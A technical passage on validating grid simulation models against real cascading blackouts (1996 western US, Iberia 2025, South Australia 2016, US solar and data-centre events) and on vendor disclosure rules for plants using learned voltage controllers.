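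In their reply, Kosterev and colleagues conceded that a program can produce growing oscillations in several ways, and that a good fit for one condition "may not be a good fit for other conditions". They defended their own version on physical grounds. The weather made motor loads likely, whereas Powertech had changed a converter setting from 5 to 9 degrees only because that improved the fit. Relying on physical grounds seems right, since the oscillations alone could not show which version was correct. Oreskes and colleagues had warned about non-unique models five years before the paper appeared, and these two versions are an example.

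Hauer's contribution may be the most useful for the forty plants. Between 1988 and 1994, a western working group had studied the planning models using tests and smaller disturbances. According to Hauer, the group had already reported every model error that Kosterev and colleagues found, "with the arguable exception" of the DC line. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the recommendations had been approved but nobody had implemented them. Earlier studies had given the DC line low priority because changes to its controls had little effect on damping. The control mode that caused trouble mattered only when voltage fell far enough for the converters to reach their limits. Ordinary disturbances thus revealed most of the model's errors, but not the one in a control mode that only an extreme state would trigger.

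### Replay and prediction

A model's match with a recorded blackout is much stronger evidence when engineers predicted the outcome than when they replayed it, because in a replay they know the outcome and can keep changing the model until it fits. Suppose they can accept or reject each of five changes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 versions. If all 32 are wrong, but each has an independent 10% chance of matching the recording by luck, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%, compared with 10% for a single wrong version chosen in advance.

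The 1996 study is better than a blind search because the engineers had reasons for their changes beyond improving the match with the real event. They knew, for instance, how steam plants respond to a fall in frequency. The load change had the weakest independent justification. The engineers made it last, to improve the match when the simulation still had more damping than the real grid.

Builders can strengthen the evidence for a tuned model by running it, without further changes, on another event. Hauer asked for a similar test, which was whether the improved model also reproduced the 1992 and 1993 trips of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. The grid had recovered from those trips with damping of 7.5% and 4.5%. The printed reply does not give an answer. Success would have shown that the model could distinguish stable conditions from unstable ones, which a match to one unstable event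 cannot establish.

### Matching the statistics of many blackouts

Statistical validation doesn't require a model to reproduce the exact sequence of failures in a blackout. The best-known example is the validation of OPA, a blackout model. *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* (Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues, 2019) compared OPA with the blackout record of the western North American grid.

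On each simulated day, every line in OPA has a small probability, p₀, of failing by itself. If a line fails, the program recalculates the power flows and adjusts the generators, cutting off customers only where necessary. Any line that becomes overloaded then fails with probability p₁. The program repeats these steps until no more lines fail. Demand grows by about 2% per simulated year, and the lines involved in each blackout get more capacity, to imitate how utilities repair weaknesses after a failure.

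Carreras and colleagues first looked for parameter values that made a 1,553-bus version agree with the western data, and found several sets that did. Real data limited the range for p₀ and for the spare generating capacity. The daily variation in demand came from New England records. Nobody can measure p₁ directly, because it combines several physical causes, so the researchers adjusted it within a plausible range until the output fitted.

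Carreras and colleagues compared simulated and real blackouts by size as a share of demand, number of lines lost, number of rounds of failure, and average propagation, λ. Propagation is the number of outages in one round divided by the number in the round before, so if 100 first-round outages lead to 20 second-round outages, λ is 0.2. The size data covered North American blackouts, but the line data came from one western utility, which recorded 8,864 outages in ten years. The researchers had to assume that this utility was typical of the whole region.

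They call the agreement on blackout size very good for both the 1,553-bus network and a 2,504-bus version, and the agreement on propagation satisfactory over the first 20 rounds. They show the agreement in plots but give no numerical measure of it. The 2,504-bus result was partly a prediction, because they set its p₀ and p₁ by applying a fixed scaling rule to the smaller network's values.

With the same rule, Carreras and colleagues found that the comparison "fails fairly badly" on the 19,402-bus network. In this more detailed network, 56% of the lines were on tree-like branches that connect to the main grid at only one point, compared with 11% in the smallest network. When the researchers collapsed these branches, the model matched the data again. They then restored the branches and cut p₁ tenfold on those lines, and the full network agreed very well with the data. They had a qualitative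 reason to lower p₁, since any outage on a branch cuts off customers and leads OPA to upgrade the line, but they chose the factor of ten because it fitted the data.

The scaling rule worked on a network similar to the one its parameters came from but failed on one with a different structure. Carreras and colleagues could find and repair the failure because they had decades of blackout data for comparison. The planner has no such data for a grid with learned controllers, so a similar failure could go unnoticed.

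The largest blackouts are the most useful test of the model. Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, so very large events are much more common than conventional risk analysis predicts. If the chance of exceeding a given size halved with every extra 100 megawatts, a blackout 1,000 megawatts larger would be about 1,000 times rarer. In the real record, the chance falls far more slowly. Bialek and colleagues argue that a model that cannot reproduce the heavy tail even roughly is not valid for long cascades, but they treat a good match as only a positive sign.

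OPA leaves out most of what matters at the forty plants. Its power-flow approximation ignores reactive power and assumes normal voltage everywhere, so no plant in it can respond to a voltage dip. It also omits the timing of events and much of the detail of how outages spread. Carreras and colleagues state that OPA estimates long-term risk on an evolving grid, not short-term risk on a fixed one. The planner needs the short-term risk because the question is about the next heatwave.

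### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

A model that holds voltage constant could not have reproduced the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a web page from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes it as the first blackout in continental Europe's interconnected grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage. A 49-member expert panel published its final report in March 2026, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the findings in detail.

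In the half hour before the collapse, operators dealt with two episodes of oscillation by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which worked but also raised voltages. Many Spanish wind and solar plants were running at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Absorbing it holds voltage down. Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, so they also absorbed less reactive power and voltage rose further. Albustami and Taha (2025) put the drop in absorbed reactive power at about 100 megavars in *The Iberian Blackout*, which they later updated with the panel's findings.

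At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage protection, which removed 355 megawatts of generation and 165 megavars of reactive power absorption. Nineteen seconds later 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and 928 megawatts more followed almost at once across several provinces. Each loss raised the voltage at the remaining plants. By 12:33:24 the last link to the rest of Europe had disconnected.

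Studies of cascading outages mostly follow overloaded lines and the relays that disconnect them. Albustami and Taha explain that the Iberian cascade spread instead from one plant's overvoltage relay to the next. Just before the Granada trip, the transmission voltage there was 417.9 kilovolts, inside the usual European range of 380 to 420. But overvoltage relays often measure voltage elsewhere, either inside the plant or on the far side of its transformer, so a simulation that checked only the main grid could have shown nothing wrong. A detailed dynamic simulation can represent such a cascade, but only if it includes the relays with their true settings.

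The official requirements would have been a poor source for those settings. The panel found that some plants had overvoltage thresholds below the required limits, and that some tripped instantly when a delay would have let a brief spike pass. Several large conventional generators delivered their required reactive power less than 75% of the time. A simulation built from the requirements would have kept some plants connected that actually tripped, and would have overstated the grid's voltage support.

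The panel used simulation to examine what could have stopped the collapse. Power Magazine reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would not have stayed synchronised with the rest of Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values", inertia being the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines. Both findings concern events that did not happen, so their credibility depends on the model. The inertia finding is probably safer, since it does not need an exact figure. To work out how large a reserve would have been enough, the panel would need to know when each plant's protection would act.

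WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) reproduces the panel's caveats. Some plant owners had no fault records, so the panel could not find out why their units tripped. Many events happened within moments of one another, and some recorders' clocks were not accurate enough to put them in order. The panel had to estimate losses in parts of the system that transmission operators could not fully observe, and it warned that its sequence of events may omit some trips. pv magazine reports that distribution companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 megawatt, mainly rooftop solar. Two inverter manufacturers voluntarily supplied aggregate figures.

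Although the extreme state occurred on a heavily monitored modern grid, the record still lacked some of the data most needed to model plant behaviour. The panel recommended a standard procedure for saving a common grid model immediately after a major event, so that engineers in different countries can simulate it from the same starting point. It also asked operators to investigate every unexpected generator trip in normal operation, which could reveal wrong settings before a cascade occurs.

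Albustami and Taha have since built a screening method that calculates the voltage at each overvoltage relay and predicts which plants will trip next. On a 2,000-bus test system that reproduces the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a further trip within the time the relays take to act. They checked its predictions against a more detailed simulation, so the result shows that engineers can compute this kind of cascade quickly once they know the mechanism. It does not show whether the method would have raised an alarm in Spain that morning, which depends on relay data that operators may not have had. The mechanism is apparently not unique to Iberia, since Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E investigators had also blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia.

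### After the controllers change

Matching a past cascade only partly validates a model for a grid with the forty plants. The 1996 study left the network equations unchanged, and they still apply. A load model that reproduces a real voltage collapse is also worth keeping, although air conditioners and motors change over time. But the planner has to replace the old controllers with learned ones that no replay has tested. Conventional inverter software has already surprised planners in this way, in South Australia in 2016 and in several US events.

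The swap can also expose errors that the replay had hidden. Suppose, for simplicity, that contributions to damping add up. In the real grid, the loads contribute −5% and the old controllers −2%, for a total of −7%. A tuned model has −3% for the loads and −4% for the controllers, so its two errors cancel and it fits the recording perfectly. The region then replaces the old controllers with new ones that contribute +4%, which the planner represents exactly. Nothing now cancels the error in the loads, so the model's total is +1% and its swings die away, while the real total is −1% and the real swings grow.

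Statistical agreement also loses much of its value after such a change. OPA uses a single number, p₁, to represent everything that decides whether an overloaded line fails, and nobody knows how to adjust it for a learned voltage controller. New data would build up slowly, because North America has only about 13 blackouts a year above roughly 300 megawatts, according to Bialek and colleagues.

Past cascades are more useful for rejecting models than for approving them. If the planner's simulation cannot produce growing oscillations from the conditions of 1996, or an overvoltage cascade from fixed-power-factor plants with the relay settings found in Spain, it is not ready to be used for the forty plants. Passing both tests would show that the simulation contains the mechanisms behind those two events, but the next cascade may have a different mechanism.

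Before the next ordinary line fault, the planner could also write down a forecast of how each of the forty plants will respond to voltage dips of various depths, then compare it with the recordings. Hauer's account of the western working group suggests that this would expose many of the model's errors without waiting for a blackout. It would probably miss a response that begins only when voltage falls to 60% of normal.

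## What has happened when a controller's behaviour was missing from the model?

A controller's response can depend on the number of earlier voltage dips as well as the depth of the latest one, and checks against single faults would not reveal this. Wind farms in South Australia responded this way in September 2016, and none of the grid operator's models of them included it. Similar gaps have since been found in models of North American solar plants and data centres. These cases are the closest real evidence about the forty plants, but the equipment ran conventional software, with rules and limits that people had chosen, rather than learned controllers.

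### The South Australian blackout of 2016

On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, South Australia was using 1,826 megawatts. Wind farms supplied 883 megawatts, gas plants 330, and two links from the neighbouring state of Victoria the other 613. *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the final report of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), reconstructs what happened next from high-speed recordings.

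Tornadoes damaged three transmission lines, and five faults caused six voltage dips in less than two minutes. The extra dip occurred when one line automatically reconnected while it was still short-circuited. At the Davenport substation, voltage fell to 85% of normal in the first dip, 60% in the second and 40% in the other four. Protection equipment cleared each fault within 120 milliseconds, and no single dip was too deep or too long for the turbines to withstand.

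A wind turbine enters ride-through mode when the voltage at its terminals falls below a threshold, usually between 80% and 90% of normal. Many of the turbines also counted how often this happened, and disconnected or stopped producing if the count passed a preset limit. The limit was meant to protect the turbine from repeated dips, which strain the drive train and tower and heat the resistors that help a turbine survive a fault.

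At five wind farms with identical turbines, the limit was two dips in two minutes. By 16:18:08 most of these turbines had registered a third dip, and they shut down. Three other farms had a limit of five dips, and the sixth dip exceeded it. A ninth farm, Mt Millar, had no limit, but its converters switched off during every deep dip and then raised output by only 8 megawatts a second.

| Wind farms | Dips allowed in two minutes | Output at 16:18:08 (MW) | Output at 16:18:15 (MW) |
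|---|---|---|---|
| Clements Gap, Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, The Bluff | 2 | 226 | 28 |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 191 | about 0 |
| Mt Millar | no limit | 67 | 2 |
| Waterloo | 10 | 97 | 71 |
| Canunda, Lake Bonney 1, 2 and 3 | 10 where known | 295 | 280 |

The first three rows account for a lasting loss of 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. High winds caused about 35 megawatts of it, and the preset limits caused most of the rest.

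Replacement power flowed in from Victoria through the Heywood interconnector, the larger of the two links, and rose to about 900 megawatts. Voltages across South Australia fell, and its generators began to slip out of step with the rest of the grid. About 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut its output, a relay detected the slip and correctly disconnected the link.

The state had now lost roughly half its supply, and frequency was falling at about 6 hertz per second. An emergency scheme was supposed to disconnect some customers once frequency dropped below 49 hertz, but generators do not have to stay connected below 47. At that rate, frequency falls from 49 to 47 hertz in a third of a second. The scheme needed up to a quarter of a second to act at each stage, so it could not disconnect customers fast enough to stop the fall. At 16:18:16 the whole state lost power, which cut off about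 850,000 customers.

### What the operator knew

AEMO did not know that the limit existed. Its earlier account, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2016), states that nobody disclosed the limit when the wind farms applied to connect, and that AEMO's operational and planning models both omitted it. The final report adds that AEMO knew of no other turbine model with such a limit and no earlier case of the problem anywhere in the world. Even the highly detailed EMT models that manufacturers had developed for Hornsdale and Snowtown left it out.

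The usual checks were unlikely to find this behaviour. Before a plant connected, AEMO simulated the faults it expected to be hardest to survive, which were the deepest voltage dips with the longest clearing times. Engineers rarely tested a finished wind farm with a real fault, because that would endanger the grid and the plant. Instead, they compared the model with recordings of ordinary faults over the years. Six faults in six different months could all have matched the model, because the controller's count of faults would have reset each time.

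Some people did know about the wind farms' repeat ride-through settings. AER, Australia's energy regulator, took several wind farm operators to court. The owner of Snowtown 2 admitted that the wind farm had run for three years without written approval for these settings. Three subsidiaries of the energy company AGL admitted the same failing at the Hallett wind farms, and AER reported penalties of A$3.5 million. The Federal Court of Australia made a similar finding about Clements Gap, whose turbines were running on factory settings.

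Its owner, Pacific Hydro, may not have known about those settings either. According to *Generator slapped with $1.1 million in penalties for failing to obtain approval*, a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, the court criticised the company for never assessing the turbines, which might have revealed the settings. The judge found that AEMO had been deciding how hard it could safely run the grid "on the basis of incomplete information".

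### What the later simulations showed

After the blackout, AEMO replayed it in its standard planning tool and in a new EMT model of the whole state. Both reproduced the recorded surge through the Heywood interconnector and the loss of synchronism. But the most important event, the disconnection of the eight wind farms, was an input, as the generator trips were in the 1996 replay. Engineers had to disconnect the farms by hand in the simulations at the recorded times, because nothing in the models would have made them stop.

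AEMO then ran the same faults with the eight farms riding through all six dips. In both programs, South Australia stayed connected to Victoria and remained stable. It was also stable when engineers removed a fourth line and a further 200 megawatts of wind power. So even if a planner had foreseen the exact sequence of faults and simulated it in advance, the models would probably have shown the state's grid remaining stable.

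AEMO concluded that the blackout would not have happened without the loss of wind power, although it could not rule out that the storm would have caused one later. That conclusion also depends on the models, which AEMO found too optimistic. At every wind farm, real output fell further during a fault and recovered more slowly than the model predicted. The real Mt Millar farm took up to nine seconds to recover, while its model recovered almost at once. The extra 200 megawatts in the second test leaves some room for such errors, so the conclusion is probably right.

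AEMO also simulated a single ordinary fault on a very windy day, this time allowing for Mt Millar's slow recovery. In the simulation, South Australia separated from the rest of the grid when it was importing 630 megawatts through Heywood, but not when it was importing 580. The import limit was 600 megawatts, and the actual flow could drift about 30 above it. One common fault could therefore have separated the state while operators were following the rules, even with no preset limit involved.

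Turbines at Waterloo, a wind farm that stayed connected, entered ride-through mode six times, but in the planning model they never did. Alternating-current power travels on three wires, or phases, and the planning tool uses something close to their average voltage. That average stayed above Waterloo's 85% threshold, while the real turbines reacted to individual phases. The EMT model, which calculated each phase, reproduced the response to one fault but not to the next, because its voltage was wrong by a fraction of a percent. When the voltage is close to a threshold, a planner can therefore predict the wrong response even if they know the threshold exactly.

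In the second case, Hornsdale absorbed reactive power during one deep voltage dip when it should have injected it. Snowtown 2, with very similar turbines, injected it as expected. AEMO ruled out a reversed sensor because Hornsdale had responded correctly to the faults before and after. Hornsdale made the same mistake that the learned policy 2d − 20d³ makes in a deep dip, so training is evidently not the only way to produce it.

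### Solar plants in the United States

Events in North America suggest that South Australia was not an exception. *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) is an alert from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards. Since 2016, NERC had analysed major events in which inverter-based resources unexpectedly cut their output, by more than 15,000 megawatts in total. Planning studies had predicted none of these events, and NERC could not replicate them afterwards in its own studies.

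The total combines separate events over about nine years that NERC investigated because something had gone wrong, so it cannot be used to estimate how often planning models are right. The models' failure to replicate the events afterwards is more worrying than their failure to predict them, because by then NERC's engineers knew which fault had occurred and how the plants had responded. Part of the problem was that many plant owners did not have basic data on their own equipment readily available.

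In one of the earliest events, controllers responded to something that planning models did not contain. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused a series of faults on high-voltage lines in southern California. Protection systems cleared the most serious fault within a few hundredths of a second. Nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar output disappeared, even though the fault had not cut any solar plant off from the grid.

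NERC's investigators traced about 700 megawatts of the loss to inverters that misread the grid's frequency. An inverter calculates frequency from the timing of the voltage wave, and a fault can shift that wave abruptly. At 60 hertz, one cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds. A jump of only 19 degrees in the wave's phase can stretch a single cycle to 17.5 milliseconds, and a controller that times just that cycle will calculate a frequency of 57 hertz. The inverters were set to trip instantly at 57 hertz, so they tripped, although the true frequency never fell below 59.8 hertz.

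Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that stopped injecting current when voltage left its normal range. A planning model with the right settings could have included that response but not the frequency error, because such models simulate a clean wave rather than the distorted signal that the inverters measured. Running the inverter's exact code could have reproduced the error only if the simulation also supplied that signal.

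The manufacturer then added a delay to the frequency trip. When another wildfire caused faults in October 2017, solar output fell by about 900 megawatts. This time investigators found no frequency errors, but some inverters had tripped on very brief overvoltages, another hidden response that the delay had not fixed.

### Data centres in Northern Virginia

Customers' equipment can also have hidden limits. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each time, voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for at most 66 milliseconds. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres, because their own controls had switched them to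 backup power.

Some of those controls counted dips, much as the Australian turbines had. A typical setting switched a data centre to backup after three dips in a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it manually. NERC staff call this the "3 strikes you're out" approach in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025). About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected on the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours.

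Losing demand has the opposite effect to losing generation, so frequency and voltage rose. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitors. The event did no serious harm, but planners had prepared for sudden losses of generation, not for a loss of demand on this scale.

Models of such loads have improved slowly. Eight months later, *Data Center Load Loss* (Bauer, 2025), a NERC presentation, still listed the ride-through response of all facilities as something NERC needed to understand. In April 2026, NERC (2026) reported many unexpected disconnections of computing loads in the eastern and Texas grids since 2022, none of which planning studies had predicted. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) described existing standards and industry practices as inadequate, and a technical guide to modelling the new loads was still in draft.

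The following month, NERC issued a formal alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It urges planners to use, at minimum, a model called PERC1, which represents equipment that stops drawing power and later reconnects. It also calls for detailed recordings of how data centres respond to disturbances and a check of each model against the finished facility.

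One proposed test is to raise and lower the voltage by at least 10% where possible before a data centre enters service. That would catch gross errors, but a facility could pass and still disconnect in a real fault like the one in July 2024, when the voltage fell by 60% to 75%.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, reports that a 230-kilovolt line failed mechanically and protection cleared the fault normally. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power. This loss of demand raised the voltage, and a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts then disconnected. The net fall in demand was about 3,800 megawatts. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called it the largest such event PJM had experienced and gave the facilities' voltage ride-through performance as the likely cause.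 Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

PJM mentions only one fault in its preliminary account, so a three-dip counter may have had little to do with the 2026 event. If so, a planner who had added the 2024 counter to every data-centre model could still have missed it. The second wave was also a small overvoltage cascade of the kind seen in Spain. A model with a single low-voltage threshold for every data centre would have left that wave out.

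### What carries over to learned controllers

Hidden thresholds are the clearest parallel to learned controllers. The Australian counters went unnoticed because ordinary faults seldom came close enough together to reach the limit. A learned controller could develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it. If it receives measurements from the last minute as well as current ones, it may respond differently to a third dip than to a first. The planner should therefore test the forty plants on sequences of dips, including shallow dips that are harmless on their own.

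Identical units also responded together. The five Australian farms with the same turbines and the same limit lost 198 of their 226 megawatts, most of it in one step. A few turbines kept running because they experienced only two dips deep enough to count. Differences in local voltage might also keep some of the forty plants running, but the planner could not rely on that in a fault that lowers voltage across the region.

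The forty plants would also have conventional protection, which could include a dip counter outside the learned policy. A simulation that ran the policy perfectly but left out the counter would repeat the Australian error. Updates could also cause a mismatch between the simulation and the plants. In its 2025 alert, NERC urges owners to check that new firmware has not reset control settings to the factory defaults.

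The comparison with learned controllers does not extend to fixing the problem, because a limit of two dips in two minutes can be written on one line of a data sheet. Once AEMO knew to ask, most owners could tell it their limits, and engineers could raise them. The limit rose from two dips to at least six at the five farms, and from five to twenty at Hornsdale and Snowtown. On 3 March 2017 three severe faults hit the state within two seconds, and those of the five farms that were running stayed connected through all three. AEMO thinks the old settings would probably have disconnected some or all of their turbines.

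A trained network has no separate line of code for its response to repeated dips, and the vendor may not know what that response is. Testing can find bad responses but not all of them, because there are already too many possible inputs to check, and sequences of dips multiply that number. Retraining the controller to correct one response could also change others.

The planner could be better off than AEMO was in one respect. The wind farm models were separate programs written to imitate the turbines, and they lacked one of the turbines' functions. If the planner can run the plants' actual policy, the simulation will include even responses that nobody has discovered, but the planner will still have to find the sequence of events that triggers a bad one.

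## What should vendors disclose, and do disclosure rules work?

The planner can run the forty plants' actual policy only if the vendor provides it, and errors can be introduced as the model passes from vendor to plant owner to planner. This happens even with conventional controllers, whose settings fit on a data sheet. North American planners often use different numbers from those owners report from the field.

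### Levels of disclosure

Vendors can disclose anything from a few settings to the data used to produce the policy. They don't have to follow the order of the levels in the table, and could publish the tested range while keeping the code secret.

| What the vendor provides | What a modeller can check | What the vendor risks |
|---|---|---|
| Generic model with parameters | Whether each parameter matches the plant's settings | Very little, because the equations are public |
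| Black-box EMT model | The model's response to any simulated fault | Competitors imitating the controller's behaviour |
| Compiled product code | The response of the code that runs in the plant | Reverse engineering, and attackers looking for inputs that trip the plant |
| Source code or network weights in escrow | After release, the rule itself and how sharply its output can change | A leak of its main trade secret |
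| Training data and tested range | Whether a scenario is unlike anything in training or testing | Exposure of customers' records and training methods |

A generic model is a standard set of equations in which the owner fills in numbers such as gains and voltage thresholds. Planners use generic models to study large grids because they are simple and anyone can read them. But the equations are fixed, so they cannot represent a policy with a different shape. For example, suppose the policy is 2d − 20d³, where d is the fractional drop in voltage. If the generic model accepts only one voltage gain, the vendor would enter 2, and the planner would unknowingly simulate the droop rule 2d.

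A black-box EMT model may be a separate program that imitates the product, as the South Australian wind farm models were, and the imitation can differ from the product. Using the product's own compiled code removes that source of error, and some manufacturers already provide it. In workshop slides published by NERC (2025), the turbine maker Vestas says it puts its turbines' control code into an encrypted file that runs in several simulation programs. Its competitor Siemens Gamesa links every model to one version of its turbine software. A vendor could package a learned policy the same way, because a trained network is a short program with a long list of numbers, called weights.

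Encryption protects a learned policy less than it protects hand-written code. A competitor who can run the model can feed it millions of voltages, record the outputs and train another network to imitate them. An attacker could use the model to search for a voltage pattern that makes the plants disconnect. The planner needs to run the same search, so a vendor cannot block such searches without making the model much less useful.

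Escrow means that an independent party holds the material and releases it only under agreed conditions, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or an official investigation. Until then, the planner can't use it to check anything, although the escrow agent could confirm that the deposited code compiles into the file installed at the plants. With a policy's weights, software can search for bad inputs far more efficiently and calculate an upper limit on how fast the output changes, although nobody can read the policy's rule directly from the weights.

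Training data show which conditions the controller has encountered. A list of ranges is easier to share but can mislead unless the planner also knows which conditions occurred together. For example, a vendor could report training on voltages down to 50% of normal and temperatures up to 45°C even if every deep voltage dip in the training occurred on a mild day.

### The rules in force

In February 2026, the US energy regulator approved five reliability standards written by NERC. Two of them make minor changes to the data that grid operators must ask for, and the other three concern planning models. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) divides the work under those three as follows:

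- MOD-032-2 covers the data that go into planning models. Planners set the requirements, and the owners of plants and lines, among others, supply the data. Generic models, manufacturers' own models or both are acceptable.
- MOD-026-2 covers individual plants. Each owner must give its planner a dynamic model and, for most inverter-based resources, an EMT model as well.
- MOD-033-3 covers the whole system. At least once every 24 months, each planning coordinator must compare its model with the grid's real behaviour, both in steady conditions and during a local disturbance. Grid operators must supply the recordings.

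These duties fall on owners and grid companies, so manufacturers have to help only if their contracts require it. MOD-026-2 also requires what NERC calls "model verification", which means comparing a model's settings with the plant's documents. This differs from checking that a program solves its equations correctly.

NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), an August draft, required owners to provide an EMT model that included every protective function that trips the plant on voltage, frequency or current, or on quantities derived from them. This requirement would probably cover a dip counter like South Australia's. Owners also had to compare a real inverter with its model in large disturbances, or document why they could not obtain test results. The final wording may differ, because IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2025) lists two more ballots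 before NERC's board adopted the standard that October.

*MOD-026-2 Updates* (Perez, 2026) gives the timetable for Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas. MOD-026-2 took effect on 1 April 2026, and planners must publish their model requirements by 1 April 2027, but most of the owners' duties do not begin until 1 April 2029. An owner that last checked its model in 2025 has until the end of 2035 to check it again, unless the plant changes.

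The standard treats a learned policy like any other control software. Under the draft, an owner must send an updated model within 180 days of a software change that alters the plant's response, and the planner then has 90 days to review it. If the vendor retrained the policy every three months, the plants could have received two newer versions before the planner finished reviewing the first. The owner also has to decide whether retraining altered the response, which requires testing. Until 2029, the standard sets no such deadline. Perez says an owner who changes a plant in November 2026 has until April 2029 to send the new model, although Texas grid rules may require it sooner.

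At the NERC workshop, ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern states, described how it makes the 24-month comparison. Engineers pick a recent local fault, set the planning model to the conditions just before it, and compare the simulated curves with the recorded ones. They judge by eye whether the swings occur at the same time and are similar in size. These comparisons have exposed mills that should no longer have been in the model, wrong transformer settings and badly mapped loads. They are good for finding bookkeeping errors, but they reveal little about a deep dip unless one has happened in the last two years.

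Australia asks for more, as AEMO's *Modelling requirements* call for the source code of each plant's dynamic model, which may be separate from the code in the plant. Since August 2025, owners have had to supply it for two versions of a widely used planning program. A national rule, AEMC's *Confidentiality Arrangements in Respect of Information Required for Power System Studies* (2009), lets AEMO, the grid operator, share this code with other companies only in a protected form, such as compiled or encrypted. Owners also write a user guide so that engineers elsewhere can run the encrypted model. AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023, revised September 2025) cover accuracy, updates after plant changes and the encryption of EMT models. Like the US standards, these rules concern how a plant responds, whatever kind of code produces the response.

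The EU has two separate sets of disclosure duties. Its 2016 grid-connection code, which has applied to new plants since April 2019, lets grid operators request simulation models from larger plants, with block diagrams and models of the converters and protection. The code makes no special provision for learned control. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have technical documentation of their training data, design, tests and later changes. These systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

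It is unclear whether the Act would cover the forty plants. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, and a plant arguably needs its voltage controller to function. Even if the Act applied, the technical documentation would go to public authorities on request, not to grid planners. The plant owner would receive instructions for use that describe the system's known limitations, and could pass these on to the planners.

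### What NERC found in 2025

Earlier versions of the US standards were already in force when NERC examined how well models matched plants. In June 2024, it asked the owners of inverter-based resources for their protection settings, control settings and model parameters. So few replied that NERC extended the September deadline to November. NERC (2025) published the results in April.

NERC compared several records of the same settings for 150 plants, including the values owners reported from the field, those in owners' model files, and those in the interconnection-wide model, which planners share to study a whole synchronised grid.

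| Setting | Field value matches owner's model file | Field value matches interconnection-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage ride-through begins | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage ride-through begins | 52% | 37% |

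Most models correctly represented whether a plant responded to frequency, but often got the strength of the response wrong. The low-voltage ride-through threshold, which matters most for the heatwave fault, had the lowest match with the interconnection-wide model. When owners entered the value they believed their model used for this threshold, it agreed with their model file in 93% of cases. So most owners knew what their model contained, but the model did not match what they reported from the plant. The model file matched the interconnection-wide model in only 69% of cases, so more errors entered later.

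These figures count matching values but don't measure how far apart the others were. A small difference may have little effect, so the figures don't prove that 70% of plants would respond wrongly in a simulation. Owners supplied the field values, and they may have misread a form or used different units. But that would be a disclosure problem too, because a planner with two conflicting numbers cannot tell which is right.

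Many owners could not answer without help. Some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the forms, and several major owners struggled to obtain basic plant controller settings. About two-thirds of the protection settings were tighter than the inverters' full capability required, so planners who assume plants stay connected as long as their hardware allows would often be wrong. RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters’ Information Not Up to Date* reports that only 7% of owners had submitted both a generic and a manufacturer's model, as federal guidance recommends.

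Manufacturers also lack some of the information. In the NERC workshop slides, Siemens Gamesa reports significant discrepancies between the models it provided and those that reached grid operators. It normally cannot see the submitted versions. The planner may therefore have a file that has been checked neither by the manufacturer, who knows the code, nor by the owner, who is responsible for the settings.

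The rules at the time produced model files but did not ensure that they were accurate. MOD-026-2 should help because it will require owners to document that settings match and planners to review what they receive. Texas RE's *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027* still lists models that do not match real behaviour as a risk in 2026.

NERC also found that five manufacturers account for 83.1% of the reported fleet by capacity. Regulators could therefore improve most of the models by reaching agreements with those five companies. NERC addressed its follow-up alert, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), to owners and planners instead, and the recommendations were voluntary.

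### What a modeller can learn without opening the box

A modeller who cannot read the code can still vary the input and record the output. In a frequency scan, the modeller adds a small ripple to the voltage, measures the resulting ripple in the current, and repeats this at many frequencies. The ratio of current ripple to voltage ripple at frequency f is the plant's admittance, Y(f). A similar scan of the grid gives its impedance, Z(f), which is the voltage ripple that a current ripple causes. A voltage ripple therefore comes back multiplied by Z(f)Y(f). If the plant and the grid are each stable on their own, and

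|Z(f)Y(f)| < 1

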